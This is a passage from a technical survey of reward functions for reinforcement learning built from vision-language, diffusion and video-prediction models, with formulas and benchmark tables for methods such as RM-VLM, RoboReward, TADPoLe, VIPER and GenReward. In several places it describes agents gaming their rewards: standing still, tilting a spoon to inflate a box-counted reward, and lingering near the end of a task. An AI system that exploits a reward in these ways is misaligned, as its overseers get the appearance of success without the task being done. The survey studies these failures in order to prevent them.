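R = α × (score of the current image) + (1 − α) × (progress since k steps ago)

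In RingWorld, an agent trained only on scores for single images failed, and one trained only on progress succeeded. Running is also cyclic, and a progress reward could in principle keep an agent from freezing in its best pose. But Chen and colleagues did not test running, and the two images would still have to show which way the robot had moved.

On six simpler tasks, including balancing a pole and opening a drawer, RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L both succeeded every time. The differences appeared in Minecraft:

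| Task | CLIP similarity | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 59% | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 37% | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 40% | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 2% | 29% | 52% | 58% |

Each figure averages only 15 test episodes, five for the best saved policy from each of three training runs. RL-VLM-F's results also varied widely between runs. VLM-AR3L still did better on all four tasks, so judging progress probably helped.

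The accuracy of the comparisons depends on the VLM that makes them. Chen and colleagues tested several models on 100 labelled pairs per task, where guessing would score about 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash got between 70% and 91% right, while some small open models did no better than guessing on most of the tasks. CLIP similarity chose the correct image only 7% of the time on the drawer task. Because it usually ranked the worse image higher, an agent trained on it would be rewarded for keeping the drawer shut.

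### Splitting a long task into stages

If the task is to open a drawer and then close it, closing the drawer should earn a reward only after the agent has opened it. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) tracks this order with a reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages connected by arrows, where each arrow has a condition and a reward. For the drawer, the stages would be "not yet opened", "opened" and "done".

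1. A language model reads the task description and writes the reward machine, along with the simple facts it depends on, such as "the drawer is open".
2. A VLM checks which of these facts hold in each image.
3. When the condition on an arrow becomes true, the program moves to the next stage and pays out the arrow's reward.
4. The policy receives the current stage together with the image, so it can act differently before and after opening the drawer.

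The VLM now answers only simple questions about what an image shows, and the reward machine records what has already happened. But one wrong answer could leave the reward machine in the wrong stage for the rest of the episode. Parac and colleagues therefore have it keep a probability for each stage and update these probabilities according to how often the VLM is wrong about each fact.

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of opening the drawer at any step, after which it stays open. The VLM labels the drawer open 90% of the time when it is open and 10% of the time when it is closed. After one "open" label, the probability that the agent has reached the "opened" stage is 32%. After a second in a row, it is 83%. If opening the drawer is worth a reward of 1, the agent receives 0.32 at the first label and 0.51 at the second, so a single mistaken label earns it only part of the reward.

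Parac and colleagues compared this with asking the same VLM about the whole task at once, either for a verdict or for GVL progress scores. Every policy learned from recorded data:

| Task | Whole-task verdict | Whole-task progress | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 14% | 31% | 100% |
| Robot arm: open a drawer and a window | 73% | 63% | 98% |
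| Robot arm: put a cube in a drawer | 2% | 6% | 87% |
| Robot arm: close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 9% | 10% | 53% |
| 3D world: pick up red, green and blue boxes in order | 20% | 21% | 74% |

The VLM's errors still lowered success on the closing-and-locking task, where replacing its answers with correct labels raised the success rate from 53% to 97%. This was the only task that required the VLM to recognize a closed drawer and a closed window, which it did less reliably than anything else. Keeping probabilities made the most difference on the robot arm. On the task of opening the drawer and window, a version that treated every VLM answer as correct succeeded 59% of the time instead of 98%.

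Experts wrote the reward machines used to train these policies, so the table does not measure the full process from sentence to behaviour. In a separate test, the language model's reward machines were equivalent to the experts' in 114 of 120 attempts, which suggests that this step would seldom introduce errors. The method also needs some labelled episodes to estimate the VLM's error rates.

Choi, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Subgoals as Compass*, recognize stages with CLIP instead. Their main task is a small grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They divided an expert's run into 20 stages and chose two example frames for each. CLIP then compares a new image with the stage descriptions and the example frames, which gives a probability p(n | o) that image o belongs to stage n. The reward is

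r(o) = Σ wₙ p(n | o)

where the weight wₙ rises from 0 for the first stage to 19 for the last. An image that resembles none of the examples earns nothing.

Agents trained on this reward reached near-perfect success within a million steps, while those trained on CLIP similarity to the final goal, using the formula of Rocamonde and colleagues, did not learn the task. Giving CLIP a separate prompt for every stage didn't help either, so the 40 example frames seem to have been essential. Collecting those frames requires someone to do the task first, which a reward based on a sentence was supposed to avoid.

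The same method failed to teach a humanoid to get up from the floor. Choi and colleagues report that the rewards looked plausible, but that some irrelevant poses resembled the examples closely enough to earn reward. Their humanoid also had to learn from camera images, whereas the kneeling humanoid learned from joint angles, which is easier.

Their method also gives the agent reward at every step it spends in a late stage, so an agent could hack the reward by waiting near the end of a task. RM-VLM's reward machine instead gives reward mainly for moving from one stage to the next.

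### Making failures out of successful videos

A general-purpose VLM may judge robots poorly because it has seen few of them, and fine-tuning could help. But a reward model has to recognize failure, and most recorded robot data shows people or expert policies succeeding. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure by keeping the successful videos and changing the instructions.

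Most of their videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. They took up to 1,200 episodes from each of its component datasets and gave every original pair of video and instruction the top score of 5. Then they produced failures:

1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene, the robot's movements and the final state.
2. It plans other tasks that the same video would fail to complete, by different amounts.
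3. A smaller language model writes an instruction for each score from 1 to 4.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and scores against the video, and the program discards any set that is inconsistent.

If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, for instance, the same video is a complete failure at cleaning the pot. It is a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, since the robot did at least pick up the pepper. The team also made failures by keeping the original instruction and cutting the video short. All scores follow the same rubric, which considers only the final state:

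| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | A small change toward the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Lee and colleagues chose a graded score because agents in their simulated tests trained faster with it than with a learned success-or-failure label. They added natural failures from RoboArena, a project in which people compare robot policies on real tasks and score their progress. The resulting dataset had 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing, with no task description shared between the three sets. One person checked each test example and discarded those with a wrong score. The team then fine-tuned the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model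 Qwen3-VL to predict the score from the video and the instruction.

### How accurate the scores are

The test examples form a benchmark called RoboRewardBench. Its measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

Here rᵢ is the correct score for episode i and r̂ᵢ is the model's. Scoring a 5 as a 3 adds an error of 2. If all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2, which is a useful reference point. Lee and colleagues average the error over the component datasets, so one with 19 test videos counts as much as RoboArena with 1,000. These were the results in January 2026 for some of the 22 models they tested:

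| Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came eleventh, although Google DeepMind trained it specifically for robotics. GPT-5 mini did better than the larger GPT-5, possibly because GPT-5 mini had helped plan and check the test examples. The people who verified the examples could also see GPT-5 mini's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with its outputs.

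The added failures made a large difference to the overall score. Lee and colleagues retrained the 4B model with parts of the data removed:

| Training data for the 4B model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any added failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Without added failures, fine-tuning made the model worse overall than the original Qwen3-VL 4B, which had an error of 1.032. This is probably because every training video outside RoboArena then had a score of 5, so the model learned to give high scores to any similar video.

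On RoboArena, where robots failed naturally, the added failures made almost no difference. In the other datasets, the same process produced both the training and test failures, so part of the improvement may come from learning to recognize what that process produces, such as videos cut short, which look different from natural failures like a robot dropping a cup. But RoboArena uses only one type of robot, and the model had already trained on thousands of its episodes, so it is not a good test of whether the added failures help with unfamiliar robots.

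Mean absolute error also doesn't show whether a model makes many small mistakes or a few large ones. A model that is wrong by one level on four episodes out of five has an error of 0.8, and so does a model that is right on four and scores the fifth, a complete failure, as a perfect 5. An agent could learn to exploit the second model much more easily. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports one such failure, an episode with a correct score of 1 that RoboReward 4B scored as 4 and RoboReward 8B as 5.

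### Newer models on the same benchmark

In October 2026, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, published scores for more recent models, along with a reward model of their own called Flora-Rewarder:

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.848 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 |

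GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, has a lower error than the 0.665 published for RoboReward 8B, a specialized model from January. Most other general-purpose models still do worse than RoboReward 8B. Fine-tuning remains very effective, since Flora-Rewarder is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B and has less than half its error. Flora-Rewarder beats GPT-6 Astra overall because it scores partly finished tasks more accurately, but GPT-6 Astra was at least as accurate on complete successes and complete failures.

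Small differences between papers' scores on this benchmark mean little. Leng and colleagues used their own prompts and frame sampling for the general-purpose models and copied RoboReward's score from its publication. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports an error of 1.11 from its own run of RoboReward 8B. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports 0.996 for the same model on RoboArena, where Lee and colleagues had reported 0.768. Different prompts or numbers of frames may explain the differences, but a user can't assume that a published score will carry over to a new setup.

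The benchmark also tests only the score at the end of an episode. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced another robot reward model, suggests that larger models do well on the benchmark partly for this reason and partly because there are only five possible answers. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward was good at sorting finished episodes. The top-ranked tenth contained about twice the share of complete successes found in a random selection. But when they asked for a score at each moment, RoboReward 4B caught only 4% of the setbacks, because its score usually stayed the same between moments. RoboReward is therefore better suited to a single reward at the end of an episode, which is how Lee and colleagues used it on a real robot.

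### Trials on a real robot arm

Lee and colleagues started with a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning on a WidowX robot arm. One task was to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel, and the other was to pull open a drawer. RoboReward had seen neither during training. For each task they trained one policy with RoboReward 8B's scores, one with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and one with a person giving 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then tested each policy 20 times:

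| Source of the reward | Moving the toy | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

In 20 trials, successes rose from one to ten (5% to 50%) in one case and from two to sixteen (10% to 80%) in the other. Improvements this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between RoboReward and the human rewards is less certain because it is only two trials on the drawer task. The trials also don't measure how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

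Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so there were at least 86 episodes to score. A person can judge that many in an afternoon, so a reward model saves only a modest amount of labor on any one task. It saves more labor as the number of tasks grows, because each new task needs only a one-sentence description.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made errors that help explain its weaker results. It gave the top score of 5 to an episode in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but only a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 when the gripper was still holding the toy above the towel. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the video of the missed handle, it identified the objects correctly but described the gripper as closing around the handle and pulling.

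## Using a generative model's predictions as the score

A diffusion model that can draw a person kneeling has learned something about what kneeling looks like. A program can turn that knowledge into a reward without having the model draw anything, by giving it the agent's own frames and measuring how well the model's predictions fit them. The model can be useful even if it draws the simulated robot badly, because it only has to respond differently to good and bad frames.

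### Adding noise to the agent's frame

Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model with about 1.3 billion parameters. They kept the model frozen, meaning that they did not train it any further. Their method, TADPoLe, computes a reward for each environment step:

1. The policy acts, and the simulator renders the frame that follows.
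2. The program draws random noise ε₀ and mixes it into the frame, at a strength near the middle of the model's range.
3. The diffusion model predicts the noise from the spoiled frame alone.
4. The model predicts the noise again, this time with a prompt such as "a person kneeling".
5. The program compares the two predictions with each other and with the noise it really added.

Let õ be the spoiled frame, ε̂(õ) the prediction without text and ε̂(õ, y) the prediction with the prompt y. The alignment term measures how much the prompt changes the prediction:

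align = ‖ε̂(õ, y) − ε̂(õ)‖²

The reconstruction term measures how much the prompt reduces the error:

rec = ‖ε̂(õ) − ε₀‖² − ‖ε̂(õ, y) − ε₀‖²

The reward is a weighted sum of the two:

r = symlog(2000 × align) + symlog(200 × rec)

Here symlog(x) is ln(1 + x) for positive x and −ln(1 − x) for negative x, which keeps large values from dominating.

This example uses two noise values, though a real frame has thousands. Suppose the true noise is (1, 0) and the prediction without text is (0.6, 0.2), for a squared error of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. With the prompt, the prediction becomes (0.9, 0.1), and the squared error falls to 0.02. The reconstruction term is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. The two predictions differ by (0.3, −0.1), so the alignment term is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

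Now suppose that the prompt had moved the prediction just as far in the opposite direction:

| Prediction with the prompt | Alignment | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.10 | −0.38 |

The alignment term is the same in both rows because it measures only the size of the change. Only the reconstruction term shows that the prompt made the second prediction worse, and it has a tenth of the weight. Luo and colleagues chose the weights to keep the reward roughly between 0 and 1. If every value in the table were a thousand times smaller, the rewards would fall in that range, at 0.22 and 0.11, but the second frame's reward would still be half the first's.

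### Whether the terms measure what they should

The alignment term is based on Luo and colleagues' hypothesis that a prompt changes the model's prediction more when the frame fits it. Without a prompt, the model only has to move the noisy frame toward the nearest clean image. If it also has a prompt and finds matching features in the frame, it should go further, toward the particular kind of image that the prompt describes. Luo and colleagues expect this to hold only at moderate noise levels. With little noise, the original frame is easy to recover and the prompt hardly matters. With too much, nothing recognizable remains, and the model generates a general picture whatever the prompt. They chose the middle of the range after a very small check, in which they plotted the reward for one image with two prompts and for one prompt with two images.

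One of the paper's illustrations suggests that the argument can fail. Stable Diffusion was given a noised video of a simulated dog that had collapsed, along with the prompt "a dog walking". When it removed all the noise, it tended to draw the dog standing or walking. A prompt can apparently change the prediction a lot because the frame does not fit it, so the alignment term might reward the wrong frame.

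Luo and colleagues intended the reconstruction term to measure naturalness. If the model can predict the exact noise, it can restore the original frame, so the frame probably resembles the pictures the model was trained on. But the term is the difference between two errors, and a strange-looking frame may raise both, in which case the subtraction would cancel much of the effect.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, worked out what such a difference measures, in a study of images and captions that did not involve reinforcement learning. For an ideal noise predictor, they average the difference over random noise, add it up over all noise levels and halve it. The result is exactly

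log p(image | text) − log p(image)

This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the text makes the image. An image that is very improbable as a photograph can still score well if the text makes it much more probable. In theory, the reconstruction term therefore also measures fit to the text, and naturalness affects it only indirectly.

Kong and colleagues also showed that the alignment term, treated the same way, has the same average as the other term over real image-caption pairs, with less random variation. This gives some support to Luo and colleagues' hypothesis. However, the two terms agree only on average, and an agent in training produces frames unlike any captioned photograph. Stable Diffusion is also not an ideal predictor, and TADPoLe uses only one noise sample, from a narrow range of noise levels.

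Kong and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 2.1 pick a photograph's true caption from among versions with the words rearranged. On captions about relations between objects, a score based on the alignment term was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% for a CLIP model with the same text network and 50.0% for an earlier method that used the diffusion model's prediction error. The advantage depended on the relation. For "sitting on", the diffusion score got 79% and CLIP got 50%, but for "beneath", the diffusion score got 50% and CLIP got 90%. The test didn't cover ranking many images against one caption, which a reward must also do.

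Luo and colleagues never trained an agent with either term removed, so it is unclear how much each contributes, but they did vary the weights. With the weights above, the humanoid earned a true return of 262 for standing and 226 for walking. When they swapped the two weights, the return for standing fell only slightly, to 250, but the return for walking fell to 3. They chose the weights using these results, so a ground-truth reward helped set up the method, although they then reused the weights for tasks that had no such reward.

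Kneeling was one of those tasks, and 64% of the 25 people who watched the final policy agreed that it fitted "a person kneeling". The humanoid first learned to kneel on all fours and ended up on one knee, a pose that Rocamonde and colleagues would not have counted as a success. Viewers also generally found TADPoLe's agents more natural than agents trained on a CLIP reward, though this does not show that the reconstruction term made the difference.

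### Scoring a sliding window of video

TADPoLe scores each frame separately, so like the CLIP reward it cannot measure speed, or in some cases direction. Video-TADPoLe replaces the image model with AnimateDiff, a text-to-video diffusion model that processes several frames together. The program adds noise to a window of n consecutive frames and computes the two terms for each frame in it. It then moves the window along. Each frame's reward is its average over all the windows that contain it:

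rₜ = (1/n) Σ [symlog(2000 × alignₜ) + symlog(200 × recₜ)]

With n = 4, for example, frame 10 belongs to the windows 7–10, 8–11, 9–12 and 10–13. The model scores it as the end of one movement, the beginning of another and the middle of two more, so the reward for frame 10 cannot be computed until frame 13 is available.

Video-TADPoLe works better with more noise than the single-frame version uses. Each frame has its own random noise, so a detail hidden in one frame may still be visible in the next. Luo and colleagues think the model can copy such details from neighbouring frames, and that stronger noise forces it to rely on the prompt and on what it has learned about motion.

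On the prompt "a person walking", the humanoid reached an average true return of 146, compared with 275 for agents trained on the true reward. A simulated dog reached 60, compared with 280. Luo and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames and reported the best for each task. Agents consistently did worse with windows of 8 or more. They learned a coherent movement and repeated it, but their poses fitted the text less well. A longer window may give the model more evidence about smooth motion at the expense of the pose in any one frame, though Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

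Long windows do not always fail. *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, used the method with eight-frame windows that started every four steps. The team also adapted the video model to the simulator. After they fine-tuned the model's image component on just 20 still pictures of each body, the walking return was 175 for the humanoid and 118 for the dog. The humanoid's gain is within the variation between runs, but the dog's return nearly doubled.

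For robot-arm tasks, they trained a small video model on 25 expert videos from each of seven tasks and added its noise predictions to the large model's. Across nine tasks, seven of them absent from those videos, average success was 68.3% with both models, 39.8% with the large model alone, and 30.2% with the small model alone. It seems that the large model interpreted new prompts and the small one supplied information about how this robot looks and moves.

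The same study also tested whether a model can be better at scoring behavior than at generating videos. The version adapted with still pictures could not generate videos good enough for the robot arm to follow, but using it as a source of reward raised average success slightly, to 44.0%.

### Prompts that the agent satisfies by standing still

Luo and colleagues report that a user cannot control how much weight each word of the prompt carries. In "a dog walking", "dog" may carry more weight than "walking", and a motionless dog already matches "dog". They warn that an agent may therefore stay still for some prompts. Rewording the prompt may help.

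The formula helps explain this weakness. TADPoLe compares the prediction for the full prompt with the prediction for no prompt, so the noun's effect on the prediction counts toward the reward. Using "a dog" as a neutral prompt, as Rocamonde and colleagues did with "a humanoid robot", might isolate the movement, but Luo and colleagues did not try this.

TADPoLe can also interfere with a reward that already works. When Luo and colleagues added it to a sparse success signal on 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, the average success rate fell from 50.6% to 42.2%. Agents trained with the combination opened a door in 40% of trials, while those trained with the success signal alone never did, but the success rate for closing a window fell from 93% to 30%.

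The method has two further drawbacks. Fresh noise at every step can make separate training runs end in different behaviour, and computing each reward requires two predictions from a very large network.

### Rewarding an agent for looking like an expert

TADPoLe and Video-TADPoLe accept any sentence as a goal. Three related methods, VIPER, Diffusion Reward and XIPER, define the task through a choice of expert recordings instead of a sentence. They train a video model on these recordings and reward the agent for producing similar video.

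VIPER, from Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, uses a model that predicts the next frame from the frames before it. After each step, the program looks up how probable the model considered the frame that actually followed:

rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The reward is high when the humanoid moves as the experts did, because its next frame is then fairly probable, and low when it falls over, because that frame is improbable. The reward depends on several frames, so it can reflect movement as well as pose.

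However, the most probable behaviour differs from typical expert behaviour. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A typical run of 1,000 flips has about 600 heads, but the single most probable run is all heads, which practically never happens. Under VIPER's formula, a head earns ln 0.6 = −0.51 and a tail ln 0.4 = −0.92. An agent that could choose its flips would learn to choose heads every time, because that earns −511, while copying the typical mixture earns −673.

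The solution is to reward variety as well. In theory, the added reward should equal the entropy of the agent's behaviour, a measure of its unpredictability. This is 0 for an agent that always chooses heads and 673 for one that flips like the real coin. Adding it brings the totals to −511 and 0, so the realistic agent now scores higher. Entropy is hard to compute for video, so VIPER uses an exploration bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the agents' behaviour collapsed without it.

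Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks. Its agents came close to expert performance on 15 simulated control tasks and seven Atari games. On six robot-arm tasks, they did better than agents trained on the tasks' own sparse rewards, because VIPER gives feedback at every step. In most of these tests, the experts were agents that had already learned from the true reward, so the results show that VIPER can recover a behaviour from video, but not that it can specify a new one. The video model takes a label from a fixed list to select the task. Escontrela and colleagues suggested text-to-video models for future work.

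A video model also learns to predict details irrelevant to the task. In the expert videos of Pong used for VIPER, the opponent's score was always zero. Once the opponent scored a point, the scoreboard no longer matched those videos and the agent began to play erratically. Covering the scoreboard made its play more stable. On the robot-arm tasks, consecutive frames were so similar that the model gave high probability to a motionless arm, and agents learned to stay nearly still. Using only every fourth frame fixed this. Agents trained with TADPoLe can also earn reward by standing still, but for a different reason.

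### Rewarding predictable situations

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, also train a video model on expert recordings, but they do not check the frame that actually followed. A diffusion model predicts the next frame from the previous two, and the reward is higher when its possible predictions are more alike. Formally, the reward is the negative entropy of the predicted frame z given the recent frames c:

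r = −H(p(· | c)) = E[log p(z | c)]

Suppose the model gives one next frame a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. VIPER would give a reward of −0.11 if the first occurred and −2.30 if the second did. Diffusion Reward gives the average, −0.33, whichever occurs. If the model gave each frame a probability of 0.5, Diffusion Reward would give −0.69. In effect, the agent gets more reward for reaching situations like those in the expert videos. Huang and colleagues found that predictions were most alike after expert behaviour and generally became more varied as they mixed in more random actions.

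They argue that the entropy reward copes better with new tasks than VIPER, which may give good behaviour a low score because the exact frames are unfamiliar. When they used the same diffusion model for both rewards on two difficult robot-hand tasks, the entropy reward led to better learning.

In the main experiments, Diffusion Reward outperformed the best alternative by 38% on seven robot-arm tasks and by 35% on three robot-hand tasks. It also helped agents learn five arm tasks that were not in the expert videos. But the full reward includes a novelty bonus and the environment's own success signal, which Huang and colleagues call crucial for complex tasks. They gave the same signal to the competing methods, so the comparison is fair, but the method still needs another way to detect success. For a pen-turning task, they removed the novelty bonus because it could make the robot hand drop the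 pen. They too left language goals to future work.

### Experts that look different from the agent

VIPER and Diffusion Reward need expert videos that look like the agent's own environment. XIPER, which Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, published in June 2026, relaxes this requirement. A translation network T first redraws each of the agent's frames in the style of the expert videos, for example by turning a grey robot orange. The program then computes VIPER's reward on the translated frames:

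rₜ = ln p(T(oₜ) | T(oₜ₋ₖ), …, T(oₜ₋₁)) + exploration bonus

The translation network learns from recordings of random actions in both settings. It needs no frame-by-frame matching between them and no expert demonstrations in the agent's setting.

Yang and colleagues tested XIPER on eight tasks in which the agent and expert had different colours, and on three in which the agent's body was thicker. It beat the competing methods on most of them. Plain VIPER still worked reasonably well when the colours differed, but its performance collapsed when the bodies differed. Translation quality mattered most for precise tasks. With a moderately worse translator, the agent could still manage running and similar movements but failed completely at balancing a pole.

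Yang and colleagues also applied the reward to recordings of a real robot arm, using expert videos from a simulator. The scores rose and fell with the true reward, but the researchers did not train a policy on the robot.

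## Generating the goal and training the agent to match it

VIPER, Diffusion Reward and XIPER all need recordings of someone already doing the task. Goal generation replaces those recordings with a generated image or video. The systems differ a lot in detail but follow roughly the same procedure:

1. A generative model turns the instruction into an image or video of the task, often starting from a picture of the agent's current scene.
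2. The system brings the result into the agent's world, so that it corresponds to the agent's own body and surroundings.
3. A measure of closeness compares the agent's behaviour with the goal.
4. The agent trains with that measure as its reward, or the system picks a ready-made policy that fits the goal.

*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps fairly directly for a robot arm. Its video model takes an image of the starting scene and a description of the task, and generates eight frames in sequence, each from three camera angles. An image network turns the frames into vectors. After each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the cosine similarity between its current view and the closest generated frame it has reached so far. It has to reach the frames in order, by passing a similarity threshold for each one. If the task is to open a door, the agent gets no credit for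 resembling the last frame until it has grasped the handle. A separate progress reward encourages it to move on.

The hard part is usually matching the generated video to the agent's environment. TeViR's generator produces the simulator's own camera views, so it was presumably trained on recordings from those cameras. GenRL, GenReward, LuciBot and RLZero each handle the problem differently.

### Goals inside a world model

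Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *GenRL*, use a world model as the generator. A general video model might draw a chrome android in a temple, but a world model trained only on the agent's recordings can draw little except the agent. However, those recordings have no captions, so the world model has never seen any text. GenRL connects it to language as follows:

1. The world model trains on the agent's camera images and actions. It compresses each image into a latent state, a compact code from which a decoder can redraw the image, and makes its predictions in that code.
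2. InternVideo2, a public model that relates video to text much as CLIP relates images to text, turns eight-frame clips from the same recordings into vectors. A network called the connector learns to predict a clip's latent states from its vector.
3. The user writes an instruction, and InternVideo2 turns it into a text vector. The connector converts this into a sequence of latent states, which becomes the goal.
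4. The policy practises inside the world model and earns reward when the states it reaches resemble the goal states.

The connector is trained on video vectors but used on text vectors, which occupy a separate region, as they do in CLIP. Mazzaglia and colleagues therefore put another network, the aligner, in front of it. The aligner is trained to recover video vectors from copies with random noise added, which requires no captions. In use, it treats the text vector as another noisy video vector and moves it to where the vector of a matching video should be. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is an expert's, GenRL's average score was 0.76 with the aligner and 0.17 without it.

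The reward is again a cosine similarity:

r = cos(g(s_agent), g(s_goal))

Here s_agent is the state that the world model predicts after the policy's action, s_goal is the corresponding goal state, and g is the first layer of the decoder. The cosine made learning faster and more stable than KL divergence, which Mazzaglia and colleagues regard as the natural choice. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

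The agent may need time to reach the state where the goal begins. For example, a robot told to run may be lying on the ground, while the goal, which is only eight frames long, may start with the robot already running. A frame-by-frame comparison would then be misaligned while the robot gets up. GenRL therefore slides the goal along the imagined trajectory to find where the two match best. It compares every state before that point with the goal's first state, then compares the two sequences step by step from there.

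Since the goal consists of the world model's own states, the decoder can turn it into a picture, and the user can reword the prompt if the picture is wrong. The best wording is not always obvious. Mazzaglia and colleagues used "praying" for sitting on the knees and "spider running fast" for a running four-legged robot. They found that models like InternVideo2 are biased toward human actions, so naming the body in the prompt sometimes helps.

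GenRL also accepts a short video in place of the sentence, which can be drawn or AI-generated, and redraws it with the agent's body. A minor weakness is that the goals GenRL generates tend to include slight movement even when the task is to hold still, which somewhat lowered its performance on static tasks in a simulated kitchen.

### Adding a generated video to an existing reward

*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a general video model instead. Wang and colleagues presented the method, GenReward, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They use recordings of robot arms to fine-tune CogVideoX, a public model that turns an image and a sentence into a video. The fine-tuned model then generates a goal video for a prompt such as "pick up the blue fork", and the agent earns two kinds of reward for matching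 the video.

The video reward compares the agent's recent behaviour with the whole goal video. The program takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each and passes them through CogVideoX's own encoder, the part that compresses a video before the diffusion model works on it. If z_agent and z_goal are the resulting vectors, the reward is

r_video = cos(z_agent, z_goal)

The frame reward uses a single goal frame I*, which is the frame of the generated video that CLIP rates as most similar to the task description. It estimates how likely the agent is to reach that frame from its current state s if it takes action a:

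r_frame = F(s, a, ψ(I*)) · B(ψ(I*))

Here ψ(I*) is the vector that the image network DINOv3 produces from the goal frame. The forward network F summarizes where the agent is likely to go from its current state, and the backward network B summarizes a destination. Their dot product is large when the agent is likely to end up at that destination. Both networks learn from the agent's own experience during the first 100,000 steps and then stay fixed. Unlike image similarity, this reward can in principle favour an action that leads toward the goal before the scene looks any more like the goal frame.

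The agent trains on a weighted sum:

r = α r_video + β r_frame + r_env

The last term is the environment's own reward. In the main experiments, this is the hand-written dense reward of Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. GenReward therefore improves on an existing reward, and the results do not show that an agent could learn these tasks from the generated video alone.

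It is also unclear why the generated video has such a large effect. On a pick-and-place task, adding GenReward raised the return from 454 to 796, and Wang and colleagues report that performance dropped when they removed the video reward. But they list the video reward's weight α as 0.01 and compute the reward once every 128 steps, so it can add at most 0.02 in a 256-step episode. The frame reward has no fixed upper limit, but its weight β is only 0.00001. Small bonuses might matter early in training, when the agent earns little else, or the implementation may rescale the rewards.

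Another agent, trained on faulty goal videos in which objects teleport, had a return of 574 on the same task. A better video therefore helped, but even a video of something impossible gave some of the benefit. Training an agent on a video of an unrelated task would show how much of the improvement depends on the goal.

Further tests used a simulated walking robot in front of distracting backgrounds, with a video generator that had no fine-tuning:

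| Reward | Return |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 640 ± 74 |
| GenReward, goal frame chosen at random | 663 ± 16 |
| GenReward, goal frame chosen by CLIP | 782 ± 110 |
| GenReward, real video in place of the generated one | 784 ± 67 |

A generated video did as well as a real one here. Choosing the frame with CLIP seems to help, although the difference is about as large as the variation in the results.

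CLIP sometimes chooses a poor goal frame. In a generated video of a robot picking up an apple, the top-rated frame showed the gripper not yet fully around the apple, while the second-highest-rated frame showed a successful grasp. An agent rewarded only for reaching the chosen frame could stop just before completing the task. The agent in this test still did better than one trained on the task reward alone, perhaps because it also received the task reward for finishing.

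### Comparing outlines, positions and movements

Some tasks are hard to score from text. In *LuciBot*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to get a simulated spoon to scoop up sand. They tested the CLIP reward of Rocamonde and colleagues, which was highest when the spoon was far from the sandbox. They also had GPT-4o write a reward as code, which counted the sand inside a box drawn around the spoon. The best-scoring behaviour was to tilt the spoon at an unnatural angle in the sand, which made the box bigger.

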